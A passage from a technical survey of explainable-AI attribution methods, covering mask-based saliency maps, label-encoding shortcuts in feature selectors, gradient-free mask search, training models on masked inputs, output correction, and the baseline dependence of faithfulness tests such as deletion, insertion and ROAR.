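The same reviewer questioned whether the maps show the saliency of the classifier or of the masking network. The masker's ResNet-50 can recognise ImageNet objects, so it could outline a dog even if the classifier uses only the dog's head. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean that the two classifiers use the same regions or that the masker outlines the object whichever classifier it is given. The masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were somewhat larger, so the classifier has some influence on the masks.

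Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masker from random initial weights on CIFAR-10, and it still highlighted recognisable objects. A masker can therefore work without pre-training, but a pre-trained one may still use what it learned in pre-training. A classifier with a known shortcut would be a better test. If the classifier recognises polar bears only by the snow, a faithful masker should highlight the snow.

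### Encoding the answer in the mask

The risk is greater when the network that evaluates the mask is trained at the same time as the network that produces it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined two such methods, L2X and INVASE. Both train a selector, which receives the whole input and chooses a few features, together with a predictor, which predicts the label from those features alone. The selector is meant to learn to choose the most informative features.

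But the selector can also predict the label and encode it in the positions of the features it keeps. With handwritten digits, it could keep the first pixel for every 0, the second pixel for every 1, and so on. The predictor then only has to learn which position stands for which digit, and the pixels' values don't matter.

Jethani and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained L2X on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it keep one pixel per image. Its predictor was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all the pixels. They also proved that training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the method penalises every feature it keeps, the best solution keeps at most one feature.

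A code can also hide an important feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may best indicate the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can keep the imaging for one group and the X-ray for the other, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. Troponin then never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

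To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator network that they train on inputs with features removed at random:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta\big(y \mid R(x,r)\big)\big].$$

Here $q_\eta$ is the evaluator, $y$ is the label and $r$ is a mask that keeps each feature with probability one half. Since $r$ is independent of the image, the positions of the kept features contain no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from their values. It is then given the features that a selector chose. If the evaluator's accuracy on these is much lower than the predictor's, the selector was probably encoding the label in the positions of the features it kept.

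Retraining a network on the selected features, as Hooker and colleagues do, would not reveal the problem, because the new network could learn the code too. The remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, like the evaluator, and trains the selector to suit that predictor. The table shows the results on MNIST. The control, BASE-X, uses the REAL-X training procedure but lets the predictor learn from the selector's masks.

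| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so the pixels L2X selected contained almost no usable evidence. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that random masks, rather than some other detail of the training, made the difference. L2X failed similarly on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to guessing because about half of the X-rays were normal. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, though their ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

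The proof does not apply to Dabkowski and Gal's masker, because the classifier that judges its masks is fixed and cannot learn a code. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise this masker for giving the classifier unfamiliar inputs. But a fixed classifier may already respond to some shapes. Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier still recognised some birds from photographs with a grey, bird-shaped hole. A masker could exploit this by cutting a piece of lawn into the outline of a dog. Random colours would not prevent this, because the outline remains whatever the colour.

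EVAL-X has limits too. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that two simple ways of encoding the label can achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. Suppose a selector receives a long film review containing both "great" and "awful". It works out the verdict from the whole text, then keeps only "great" if the verdict is positive and only "awful" if it is negative. The evaluator has learned which verdict each word usually signals, so it gets the label right every time, even if neither word was about the film. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers such cases. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features were selected helps to predict the label even when their values are already known.

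### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary algorithms need only the model's outputs. Each candidate mask is an individual, and the current set of candidates is the population. The algorithm runs the model on every masked input and calculates a score, called fitness, from the output. Selection gives fitter masks a better chance of contributing to the next generation, crossover combines parts of two masks, and mutation makes small random changes.

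A mask for an image with six regions can be written as six digits, where 1 keeps a region and 0 removes it. Suppose a mask's fitness is the class probability minus 0.05 for each region kept. With parents 110010 and 011001, crossover joins the first half of the first to the second half of the second, giving 110001. Mutation then flips the fifth digit, giving 110011. If the class probability is 0.70 for the first parent and 0.90 for the child, their fitnesses are 0.55 and 0.70, so the child is likely to replace that parent. Each mask requires one run of the model, so a population of 50 over 40 generations needs 2,000 runs for one saliency map.

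Differential evolution is a variant for masks with values between 0 and 1. It takes three individuals $a$, $b$ and $c$ and forms a new candidate

$$v = a + F\,(b - c),$$

where $F$ is a fixed step size. With $F = 0.5$, $a = (0.2, 0.8)$, $b = (0.9, 0.5)$ and $c = (0.5, 0.7)$, the result is $(0.4, 0.7)$. The algorithm mixes this candidate with an existing individual and keeps whichever is fitter. The steps are large while the population is diverse and shrink as its members become alike.

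*A Model-agnostic Approach for Generating Saliency Maps to Explain Inferred Decisions* (2023) presents DE-CAM, which uses differential evolution to search for the pixels that most influence an image classifier's decision. Its maps were comparable in quality to those from methods that use a network's internals, but they took more computation.

### Genetic search over image regions

*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents E-LIME, which replaces LIME's random sampling with a genetic algorithm. E-LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The paper's main illustration has 100 superpixels, so each mask is a list of 100 zeros and ones. To compute a mask's fitness, E-LIME paints the removed superpixels black and runs the network on the resulting image. Unlike LIME,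 it does not require the user to decide in advance how many superpixels the explanation should contain.

The search takes less than a minute per image, and Wang and colleagues say it is more than ten times faster than LIME. For a photograph of a tench, a fish with red eyes, the best mask kept the eye and most of the body but dropped the front fin. They show similar maps for three other images and other classifiers, and report that the masked images can get a higher class probability than the originals. As with the porcupine photograph, the replacement itself may have raised the probability, and a fitness function that rewards confidence would not reveal this.

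The result also depends on how finely the image is divided. Nematzadeh, García-Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic local explanation*, describe two methods that choose the division automatically. The earlier one, EGAE, runs several genetic algorithms with different numbers of superpixels and combines their masks by vote. A pixel appears in the consensus map if every run kept it, and in the majority map if more than half did. The repeated runs made EGAE slower than LIME.

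Their newer method, MOGAE, adjusts the number of active superpixels during a single run. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. For example, if the goals are high confidence and a small mask, a mask that keeps 10% of the image with a confidence of 0.6 and one that keeps 30% with a confidence of 0.9 both survive, because neither is better on both goals. A third mask that keeps 35% with a confidence of 0.8 is dropped because it is worse than the second on both. The surviving masks form the Pareto front, and MOGAE takes a majority vote among them.

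Nematzadeh and colleagues tested MOGAE on a ResNet-50 that recognises citrus leaf diseases, and on images of melanoma. They measured accuracy as the distance between each map and one drawn by an expert, which is a measure of plausibility. They also counted the images that the classifier had to evaluate. MOGAE needed few evaluations and was more accurate than the alternatives in some cases.

Voting makes the map less dependent on chance, but it cannot remove an error that all the masks share. If the classifier associates the fill colour with a disease, every run with that colour will tend to include the same misleading superpixels, and voting will keep them. EGAE also discards runs that disrupt the consensus, which can hide disagreements that a user would want to see.

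### Strips of a time series

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CGS-Mask*, applied a genetic algorithm to time series, building on an earlier strip-based method called ES-Mask. A mask here consists of a fixed number of strips, each covering one variable over consecutive time steps. One strip might cover a patient's heart rate from the tenth hour to the fifteenth. The strips mark the values to replace, and the fitness is the resulting change in the prediction. For a numerical prediction it is the squared difference,

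$$\text{fitness}(m) = \big(f(x) - f(R(x,m))\big)^2,$$

summed over all the outputs if there are several. For a classifier, the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities takes its place.

CGS-Mask arranges its population of masks on a grid, and each mask exchanges parts only with its neighbours. This slows the spread of any single good solution and gives others time to develop. Masks can also change through mutation and an operation called translation. Each mask needs one model run per generation, so a 10 by 10 grid would take 5,000 runs over 50 generations.

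Lu and colleagues compared CGS-Mask with eight other methods on artificial and real data, and reported that it consistently identified important features. Questionnaire respondents also found its maps the easiest to understand. In hospital records from the 48 hours before a patient's death, the strips marked falling blood pressure, a fast heart rate and rapid breathing.

The replacement is either the variable's average over the whole period or its average over the $K$ steps before and after each point. The two can give very different results. If blood pressure falls steadily, the values before and after any point average to the value at that point. The local average then changes nothing, so a strip over the decline has a fitness of zero however much the model relies on it. The overall average replaces the decline with a flat line, so the same strip can have a high fitness. But it also creates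 a sudden jump at each end of the strip, which may itself affect the model's output.

Lu and colleagues justify their fitness function with a short proof that replacing an important value changes the prediction, provided that the replacement is not itself important. But the search depends on the converse, that a large change in the prediction means the original values were important. This does not follow if the model reacts to the replacement.

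### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is another way to search without gradients. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, use it to choose each position and size of occlusion's sliding grey square based on earlier results. After every query they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the drop in the output for untried squares and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They next try the square with the highest expected improvement, which tends to be one with a large predicted drop or high uncertainty. The Gaussian process's predictions form the final saliency map.

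The search allows eight sizes, between 50 and 150 pixels wide. Trying every size at every position in a 224 by 224 pixel image would take 401,408 queries, whereas Mokuwe and colleagues used 200. They compared the method with others on VGG16 and 500 ImageNet photographs, measuring the share of total saliency that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The method outperformed exhaustive search and meaningful perturbation and was comparable to several gradient-based methods.

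Bayesian optimisation beat exhaustive search even though it is meant to approximate the map that an exhaustive search would produce. Practitioners usually run exhaustive searches on a coarse grid, which may explain some of the difference. The score also measures plausibility, and it is lenient, since a uniform map scores 0.5 if the box covers half of the image.

### Whether gradient-free search avoids artefacts

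The coarse encodings in these searches rule out some artefacts. Neither a mask made of 100 superpixels nor a single grey square can reproduce the swirls that Fong and Vedaldi found on the rim of a cup. This protection comes from the encoding rather than the evolutionary search. Gradient descent would also avoid these artefacts if it used the same superpixels, while an evolutionary search with a separate value for every pixel could produce them.

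Within a coarse encoding, selection can still add up many small effects of the replacement on the score, as gradient descent does. A search for the largest drop in the score will move towards a mask that removes only the superpixels whose replacement happens to lower it. The search needs no gradient, because each change towards that mask raises the fitness.

Bayesian optimisation is less exposed to this because each query hides only one square, so the effects of several squares cannot add up. However, the largest square alters the image severely, covering 45% of it. The search will also concentrate its queries on a plain wall if the classifier reacts strongly to a grey square there.

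The evidence on this point is limited. Mokuwe and colleagues used only mid-grey and left blur and other colours to future work. Wang and colleagues support E-LIME with recognisable maps and higher confidence, but both are also compatible with a reaction to black patches. So are closeness to an expert's map and the questionnaire results on CGS-Mask. Among the trained maskers, Dabkowski and Gal varied the replacement as a precaution, and Jethani and colleagues tested directly for codes.

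### Comparing masks from two baselines

A user can check an evolved mask by repeating the search with a second baseline. The two baselines, such as black and a strong blur, should have different weaknesses. Everything else should stay the same, including the superpixels, the fitness function and the number of queries. Because evolution involves chance, each search needs several runs with different random seeds.

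A simple measure of agreement is the number of superpixels that two masks share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random masks that each contain 20 of 100 superpixels would score about 0.11. If runs with the same baseline score 0.7 and runs with different baselines score 0.65, the choice of baseline has little effect. If runs with different baselines score only 0.2, any report that includes the map should state the baseline. If runs with the same baseline disagree, the search needs more queries before baselines can be meaningfully compared.

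It also helps to test each mask with the other fill. For example, the mask that evolved with black can be applied to the original image with blur in the removed regions, to see whether the output still changes in the same way. If the effect disappears, the search may have exploited a reaction to black, or the blur may have left the important information in place. Looking at the blurred regions will often show which.

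Agreement between two baselines is weaker evidence when both leave the same outline or create the same jump at the end of a strip. A third baseline, such as patches from other photographs, can help in that case. One can also build the check into the search by using the smaller of the output changes under the two baselines as the fitness. A mask that works with only one baseline then scores poorly, but the search needs twice as many queries.

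## Making masked inputs familiar to the model

Comparing masks from two baselines can reveal that a model reacts to the replacement, but doesn't prevent it. One alternative is to keep a simple baseline and train the model until masked inputs are familiar to it. Another is to leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs on those inputs.

### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues call their version of the first approach counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Masks from an attribution method would match later use more closely, but computing them can take thousands of model runs per text, which is too slow during training.

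If $y$ is the correct label and $r$ the random mask, the loss for one text is

$$-\log f_y(x) - \log f_y\big(R(x,r)\big).$$

The second term determines how the model learns to treat gaps. Suppose that only "the film was" remains of a review. Some reviews with these words are positive and others negative, and the loss is lowest when the output matches the share of each. With enough data, the model therefore approaches

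$$f_y\big(R(x,r)\big) = P(Y = y \mid X_S = x_S),$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens that stay. This is close to conditional replacement, except that it averages the true labels instead of the original model's outputs. No generative model is necessary.

Hase and colleagues tested this with BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Models with counterfactual training were up to 22.9 points more accurate on these inputs than standard models. The method of removing tokens also mattered much less, although one difference of 2.23 points remained. On complete texts, counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

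### Why a lower score can be more accurate

Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the top-ranked features are removed, was lower after counterfactual training. The table shows results for random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one.

| Dataset | Task | Standard model | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.36 | 84.63 |
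| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | Findings of clinical trials | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against a text | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 35.29 | 22.19 |

The largest fall was 24.16 points, on BoolQ. Higher scores are supposed to mean better attributions, but a score can fall without the attributions getting worse. Suppose that removing the best set of words lowers the standard model's confidence by 30 points because evidence is lost and by another 25 because the model reacts to the gaps, giving a score of 55. If training eliminates the reaction, the score falls to 30, although the attribution identifies the same evidence. A search widens the difference further because it favours sets of words whose removal triggers a strong reaction. Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer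 standard models because they seem easier to explain.

The score may also fall because the model has changed. A model trained to find the right label from as little as 5% of a text may learn to use several pieces of evidence where it once used one, so it still has the others when the most important words are removed. The lower score would then be accurate for the changed model but would not be evidence about artefacts in the old one. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Sridhar and colleagues even count a low value of the same measure as a success, because it shows that the model tolerates missing features.

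The training also leaves some masked inputs unfamiliar. The comprehensiveness test keeps between 50% and 95% of the tokens, whereas the masked copies used in training keep at most 50%. Because these copies use random masks, the model may still give odd outputs for the unusual masks that a search selects. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the random seed will no longer have any influence.

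### Masking throughout pretraining

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes familiarity in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effect of an intervention on the model to within a stated tolerance, and the intervention must be valid, meaning that the model was trained on the altered inputs or explicitly regularised for them during training. By this definition, a saliency map based on grey squares is not faithful to a standard classifier, even if it accurately predicts how grey squares change the classifier's output.

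The language model Steerling-8B learns to handle missing tokens through its main training task. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, so they never encounter a blank. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which mask tokens have replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. The mask token comes to represent missing information at a position. Unlike a sentiment classifier built on BERT, Steerling-8B does the same task in training and in use.

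Madsen and colleagues use the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients and state that the model trained on the states along the path from the baseline to the real token. This is doubtful because each position in training holds either a real token or a mask, while integrated gradients uses blends of the two, such as a point halfway between "dog" and the mask. Replacing whole tokens would meet their validity condition more clearly.

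They expect weaker guarantees if masking begins only in fine-tuning, because the model has already formed its internal representations by then. But most users cannot pretrain a language model. On average across benchmarks, Steerling-8B performed within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling-8B also differs from those models in architecture and training data.

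### Adapting a finished classifier

Counterfactual training requires a model to tolerate the loss of any part of the input, but DiET, the method introduced in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023), requires it to tolerate only the loss of irrelevant parts. In a photograph of a camel, painting over the sky should not change the label, but painting over the camel may. Since the irrelevant parts are not known in advance, DiET alternates between finding masks and adapting the classifier.

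DiET starts with a copy $f'$ of the original classifier $f$, and with a mask for every training image that keeps all of it. It first adjusts the masks to reduce

$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1\big\|f'(x) - f'(R(x,m))\big\|_1,$$

which makes each mask as small as it can be without changing the output much. It rounds the mask values to 0 or 1, and then adjusts the classifier to reduce

$$\big\|f'(x) - f'(R(x,m))\big\|_1 + \lambda_2\big\|f(x) - f'(x)\big\|_1.$$

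The first term trains $f'$ to give the masked image the same output as the complete one. The second keeps the outputs of $f'$ on complete images close to those of the original classifier. DiET repeats both steps with progressively smaller masks. During training, it fills the removed pixels with a single random colour near the dataset's average.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on chest X-rays with a planted shortcut, a barely visible patch of noise on every normal image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which showed that it relied completely on the patch. They also measured the overlap between the patch and each saliency map, where 1 is a perfect match. DiET scored 0.82, and the best of four gradient-based methods scored 0.53.

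DiET trains the masks and the classifier together, so the masks could come to encode the class in their shape and the adapted classifier could learn to read it, as Jethani and colleagues found with L2X. The large overlap makes this unlikely for the X-rays. It is harder to rule out for a dataset of digits with distracting backgrounds, where the overlap was only 0.46.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen network

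Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its logits. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a complete brain scan. When black patches cover other parts of the scan, its prediction changes to "healthy", though the tumour is still visible.

Their method, MCal, first runs the network on a set of complete inputs and records the class it predicts for each, so it needs no human labels. It then removes random features from each input, runs the network again and records the logits $z$. Finally, it fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that the corrected logits predict the class that the network gave the complete input:

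$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \operatorname{softmax}(Wz+b)_{c(x)}\Big].$$

Here $c(x)$ is that class, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. Suppose black patches add 2 to the "healthy" logit of every scan. If a scan has logits of 1.5 for "tumour" and 0.5 for "healthy", masking raises the "healthy" logit to 2.5 and changes the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy". Subtracting 2 from the "healthy" logit restores the original prediction.

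The size of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of missingness. For images they used sixteen levels, from no patches missing to fifteen sixteenths missing. LIME or SHAP then runs as usual on the corrected model, which applies the correction for the level closest to the fraction missing. With four classes of brain scan, each correction has only 20 numbers, and the timed fits took five seconds or less.

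The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This guarantees the best linear correction for the data, but even that correction may be poor. Two masked scans with the same logits still get the same output after the correction, even if a tumour is visible in only one of them.

Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete inputs. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero when they match. This measure can miss serious errors. For example, if the model predicts tumours in half of the scans and masking reverses every prediction, the frequencies stay the same and the measured bias is zero.

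They tested MCal on eight medical datasets and found that it often reduced the bias more than retraining or changes to the architecture did. The results differed by type of data:

- For images, they used a vision transformer on three datasets. Retraining had the best result on the brain scans, a divergence of 0.0007. On the same scans, LIME and SHAP produced attributions with better sufficiency scores after MCal than before.
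- For text, they used the language model Llama 3.1 on two sets of medical exam questions. Retraining worked least well here, leaving divergences of 0.17 and 0.15, compared with less than 0.03 on every other dataset.
- For tables, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three datasets.

The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, because MCal had a separate correction for each level of missing features while the retrained model had to handle all levels at once. With a single correction, MCal typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on tabular data, both retraining and MCal with a single correction sometimes beat MCal with separate corrections. MCal, which takes little compute, is therefore competitive with retraining but not clearly better.

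Sridhar and colleagues also tried MCal on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, with a few selected exam questions. The answer to one question depended on the side effects of a cancer drug. After the correction, LIME gave more importance to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of that drug's toxicity. This makes the attribution more plausible, but the researchers say it still needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

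### Giving unfamiliar inputs less weight

Qiu and colleagues also leave the classifier unchanged. As described earlier, they multiply its output on each masked image by an estimate of how likely that image is to belong to the original data. A second network provides the estimate. It computes a number $h$, which is high when an image's features closely match those of some class, and rescales it:

$$s(x') = \frac{h(x') - h(\text{grey})}{h(x) - h(\text{grey})}.$$

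$s$ is limited to between 0 and 1, so the original image $x$ scores 1 and a completely grey one scores 0. Training the second network on four GPUs took 68 minutes for Pascal VOC, which has about 4,500 training photographs, and 144 hours for ImageNet.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the reweighting improved RISE's deletion score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.113. On Pascal VOC, it worsened the score from 0.187 to 0.212. The reweighted maps did better there on a modified deletion test, but that test multiplies the output by the same $s$ and so favours them. They also matched hand-drawn boxes around the objects slightly better, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

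The reweighting can create the kind of error it is meant to prevent. For occlusion, Qiu and colleagues define the importance of a region as $f(x) - s(x')f(x')$, where $f$ is the classifier's output and $s(x')$ is the second network's rating of the covered image $x'$. Suppose the classifier's output is 0.9 and stays at 0.9 when a grey square covers part of a wall. Ordinary occlusion correctly gives the wall a score of zero. If the second network rates the covered image at 0.5, the reweighted score is $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, even though the classifier's output did not change.

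Their most impressive results have a similar weakness. For about 7% of images, RISE produces nearly the same map whatever the picture shows, usually because the classifier's output hardly changes when parts are hidden. The reweighted maps highlight the object clearly, but if the classifier's output is almost constant, most of their contrast must come from $s$, and so from the second network. Participants in a 39-person user study preferred the reweighted maps, but this is evidence only that the maps look plausible.

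### Whether the attribution describes the right model

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, retrains the model on masked records, and gives the applicant an attribution from the new model. The attribution may describe the new model well, but the old one made the decision. Hase and colleagues raise much the same objection to EVAL-X, which uses a separate network to evaluate attributions. They argue that counterfactual training avoids the problem because it takes place before deployment, so the attributions explain the same model that makes the decisions. This works for future decisions but doesn't help an applicant the old model already refused.

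Bhalla and colleagues reply that the adapted classifier is almost the same as the original. On three datasets, the two gave the same label to at least 99.5% of the unmasked images. However, agreement on unmasked images doesn't show that the classifiers use the same features. In the earlier example, the model is $f_A = x_1$, and the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The table shows how much the output falls when one feature of the input $(1,1)$ changes to 0.

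| Model | Fall when $x_1$ is removed | Fall when $x_2$ is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| After ideal retraining on masked copies | 0 | 0 |
| After an ideal correction of the outputs | 2/3 | 0 |

The retrained model learns that $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can only be masked copies of $(1,1)$, so it outputs 1 for both. It now uses $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing, which the original model never did. The correction uses only the original model's output. When one feature is missing, an output of 0 can come from $(0,0)$ with either feature removed, or from $(1,1)$ with $x_1$ removed. These three cases are equally likely, and the complete input was $(1,1)$ in one of them, so the corrected output is 1/3.

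Retraining can therefore change which features matter, even if every prediction on complete inputs stays the same. Correcting the outputs, as MCal does, cannot make the model sensitive to the value of a feature it does not use. MCal is therefore safer for explaining a deployed model, provided that the model's logits still contain the necessary information. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the label may prefer the retrained model, for the reasons given by defenders of conditional replacement.

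A more convincing reply is to test the attribution on the original model. Bhalla and colleagues masked the pixels that DiET ranked lowest and checked how well the original classifier still performed. DiET's rankings generally did better than those from gradient-based methods. The planted patch is stronger evidence, because moving it had already shown that the original classifier used it. The same approach works without a planted shortcut. If the map from an adapted model highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, researchers can swap the labels between real X-rays and see whether the original model's predictions change.

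### What each option requires

| Access | Options | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before deployment | Counterfactual training or masking in pretraining | The trained model must be the one that makes the decisions |
| Training, after a decision | DiET or a retrained copy | The original model must confirm the result |
| Scores for every class, but no training | MCal or reweighting | MCal needs similar inputs, and reweighting also needs data to train a second network |
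| Only labels or written answers | None of these in their published form | Several baselines should give similar results |

Even with scores for every class, MCal can be hard to fit when there are many classes. Each correction has 1,001,000 parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger. Sridhar and colleagues recommend either penalizing large corrections or using a simpler version that rescales and shifts each logit separately, which needs only 2,000 parameters for ImageNet. The simpler version cannot use one class's logit to correct a bias in another.

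A user who receives only labels from the model can still remove features and count how often the label changes. Because there are no scores to correct, the best protection is to repeat the count with several baselines.

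## Testing faithfulness when the test also needs a baseline

A user who repeats an attribution with several baselines may get several different maps and have no way to tell which is the most faithful. Researchers usually use deletion and insertion tests to decide. But these tests also replace parts of the input, so an attribution can score well by triggering artefacts, which is one of the faults the tests should detect.

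### Rankings that depend on the baseline

*Back to the Baseline* ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 baselines. The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the choice of baseline, as it did on a vision transformer with nine baselines. Anyone promoting a new method could therefore pick the baseline that ranks it first, and readers could not tell from the published scores.

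Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet-50, though less so on the transformer. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

The shapes of the two curves explain much of this difference. Suppose that images are off-distribution when more than 20% of their pixels come from the baseline. In the deletion test, suppose that the classifier's output is 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pixels are removed, and 0 after that. Off-distribution images then contribute only 22% of the area under the curve. In the insertion test, suppose that the output is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 after 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels are restored, and 0.9 after that. Images stay off-distribution until 80% of their pixels are restored, so off-distribution images contribute 66%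 of the area.

*Back to the Baseline* also suggests why the insertion rankings are stable. Every insertion test starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, and the attribution that moves the classifier away from its response to that image in the fewest steps scores best. A stable ranking may therefore mainly reflect how the classifier responds to off-distribution images.

This does not make deletion the safer test. Two attributions get different deletion scores because the output collapses earlier for one than for the other, and a few conspicuous grey patches can cause the collapse. The scores can therefore depend on this artefact even if the area under the curve before the collapse comes from nearly normal photographs.

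### The same dependence in a linear model

*Back to the Baseline* traces the problem to linear models, which don't behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$. Replacing feature $i$ with zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5, changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average. The size of the change therefore depends on both the weight and the input when the feature is replaced with zero, but only on the weight when noise is added.

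The earlier model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at $(1, 3)$. The table shows the average output after altering one feature.

| Altered feature | Zero replacement | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 (a change of −2) | 6 (a change of +1) |
| $x_2$ | 2 (a change of −3) | 5.5 (a change of +0.5) |

Zero replacement has a larger effect on $x_2$ than on $x_1$, and the reverse is true of added noise. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that the deletion test favours occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients under zero replacement, because in a linear model these methods rank features by weight times input. Under added noise, it concludes that the test favours methods based on the plain gradient, which equals the weights.

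The conclusion about noise contains a sign error. A lower output scores better on the deletion test, and this noise raises the output whenever the weight is positive, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, not the largest. In the example, altering both features gives an average output of 6.5. The outputs after the two steps sum to 12.5 if $x_1$ goes first and to 12 if $x_2$ goes first, so $x_2$ should go first under both baselines. Ranking by weight gives the worst possible score. It would give the best score if the test subtracted the noise or gave better scores for large changes in either direction.

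The broader claim still holds after the correction. At the input $(2, 1)$, the output is again 5, but zero replacement lowers it by 4 for $x_1$ and by 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should go first. The effect of added noise depends only on the weights, so $x_2$ should still go first under that test. The two tests therefore favour opposite rankings for the same model. This result does not directly explain the rankings on photographs, because there the researchers replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them.

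### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues ran their experiments with altered photographs and new networks as part of a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR computes an attribution for every image in the dataset, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Replacing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should leave the new network little to learn from, so lower accuracy counts as better.

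Cai, Ardoin and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR found many popular attribution methods no better than a random ranking. They suspect the test is at fault, because it assumes that an attribution should find every feature that is useful for the task. An attribution should find only the features the model uses, which may be far fewer. For example, if the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the model is $f_A = x_1$, a correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first. But a new model trained without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would count the correct attribution as a failure.

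Cai and colleagues identify a further problem with negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores stay until the end, even though they can still help a new network recognise the class. Suppose that without a patch of sky, a classifier's logits are 2 for "kite" and 1 for "eagle", which gives "kite" a probability of 0.73. The patch adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 1.5 to the logit for "eagle", so the probability of "kite" falls to 0.62. The patch gets a negative score for "kite" although it raises the logit for "kite". After ROAR removes the pixels that show the kite, the patch may be the best remaining evidence for that class.

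They demonstrated this with integrated gradients by removing 90% of the features in different orders. Networks trained on the top-ranked features were over 20% more accurate than those trained on the features that remained after ROAR. When they ranked features by the absolute value of their scores, removing the top 90% gave an accuracy 6% below that of random removal. By that measure, the attributions did contain information about which features matter.

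They recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. Fine-tuning the original network, or only its last layer, saves time over training a new one. Adjusting only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the original model, which partly answers Hase and colleagues' objection that a retrained network is a different model.

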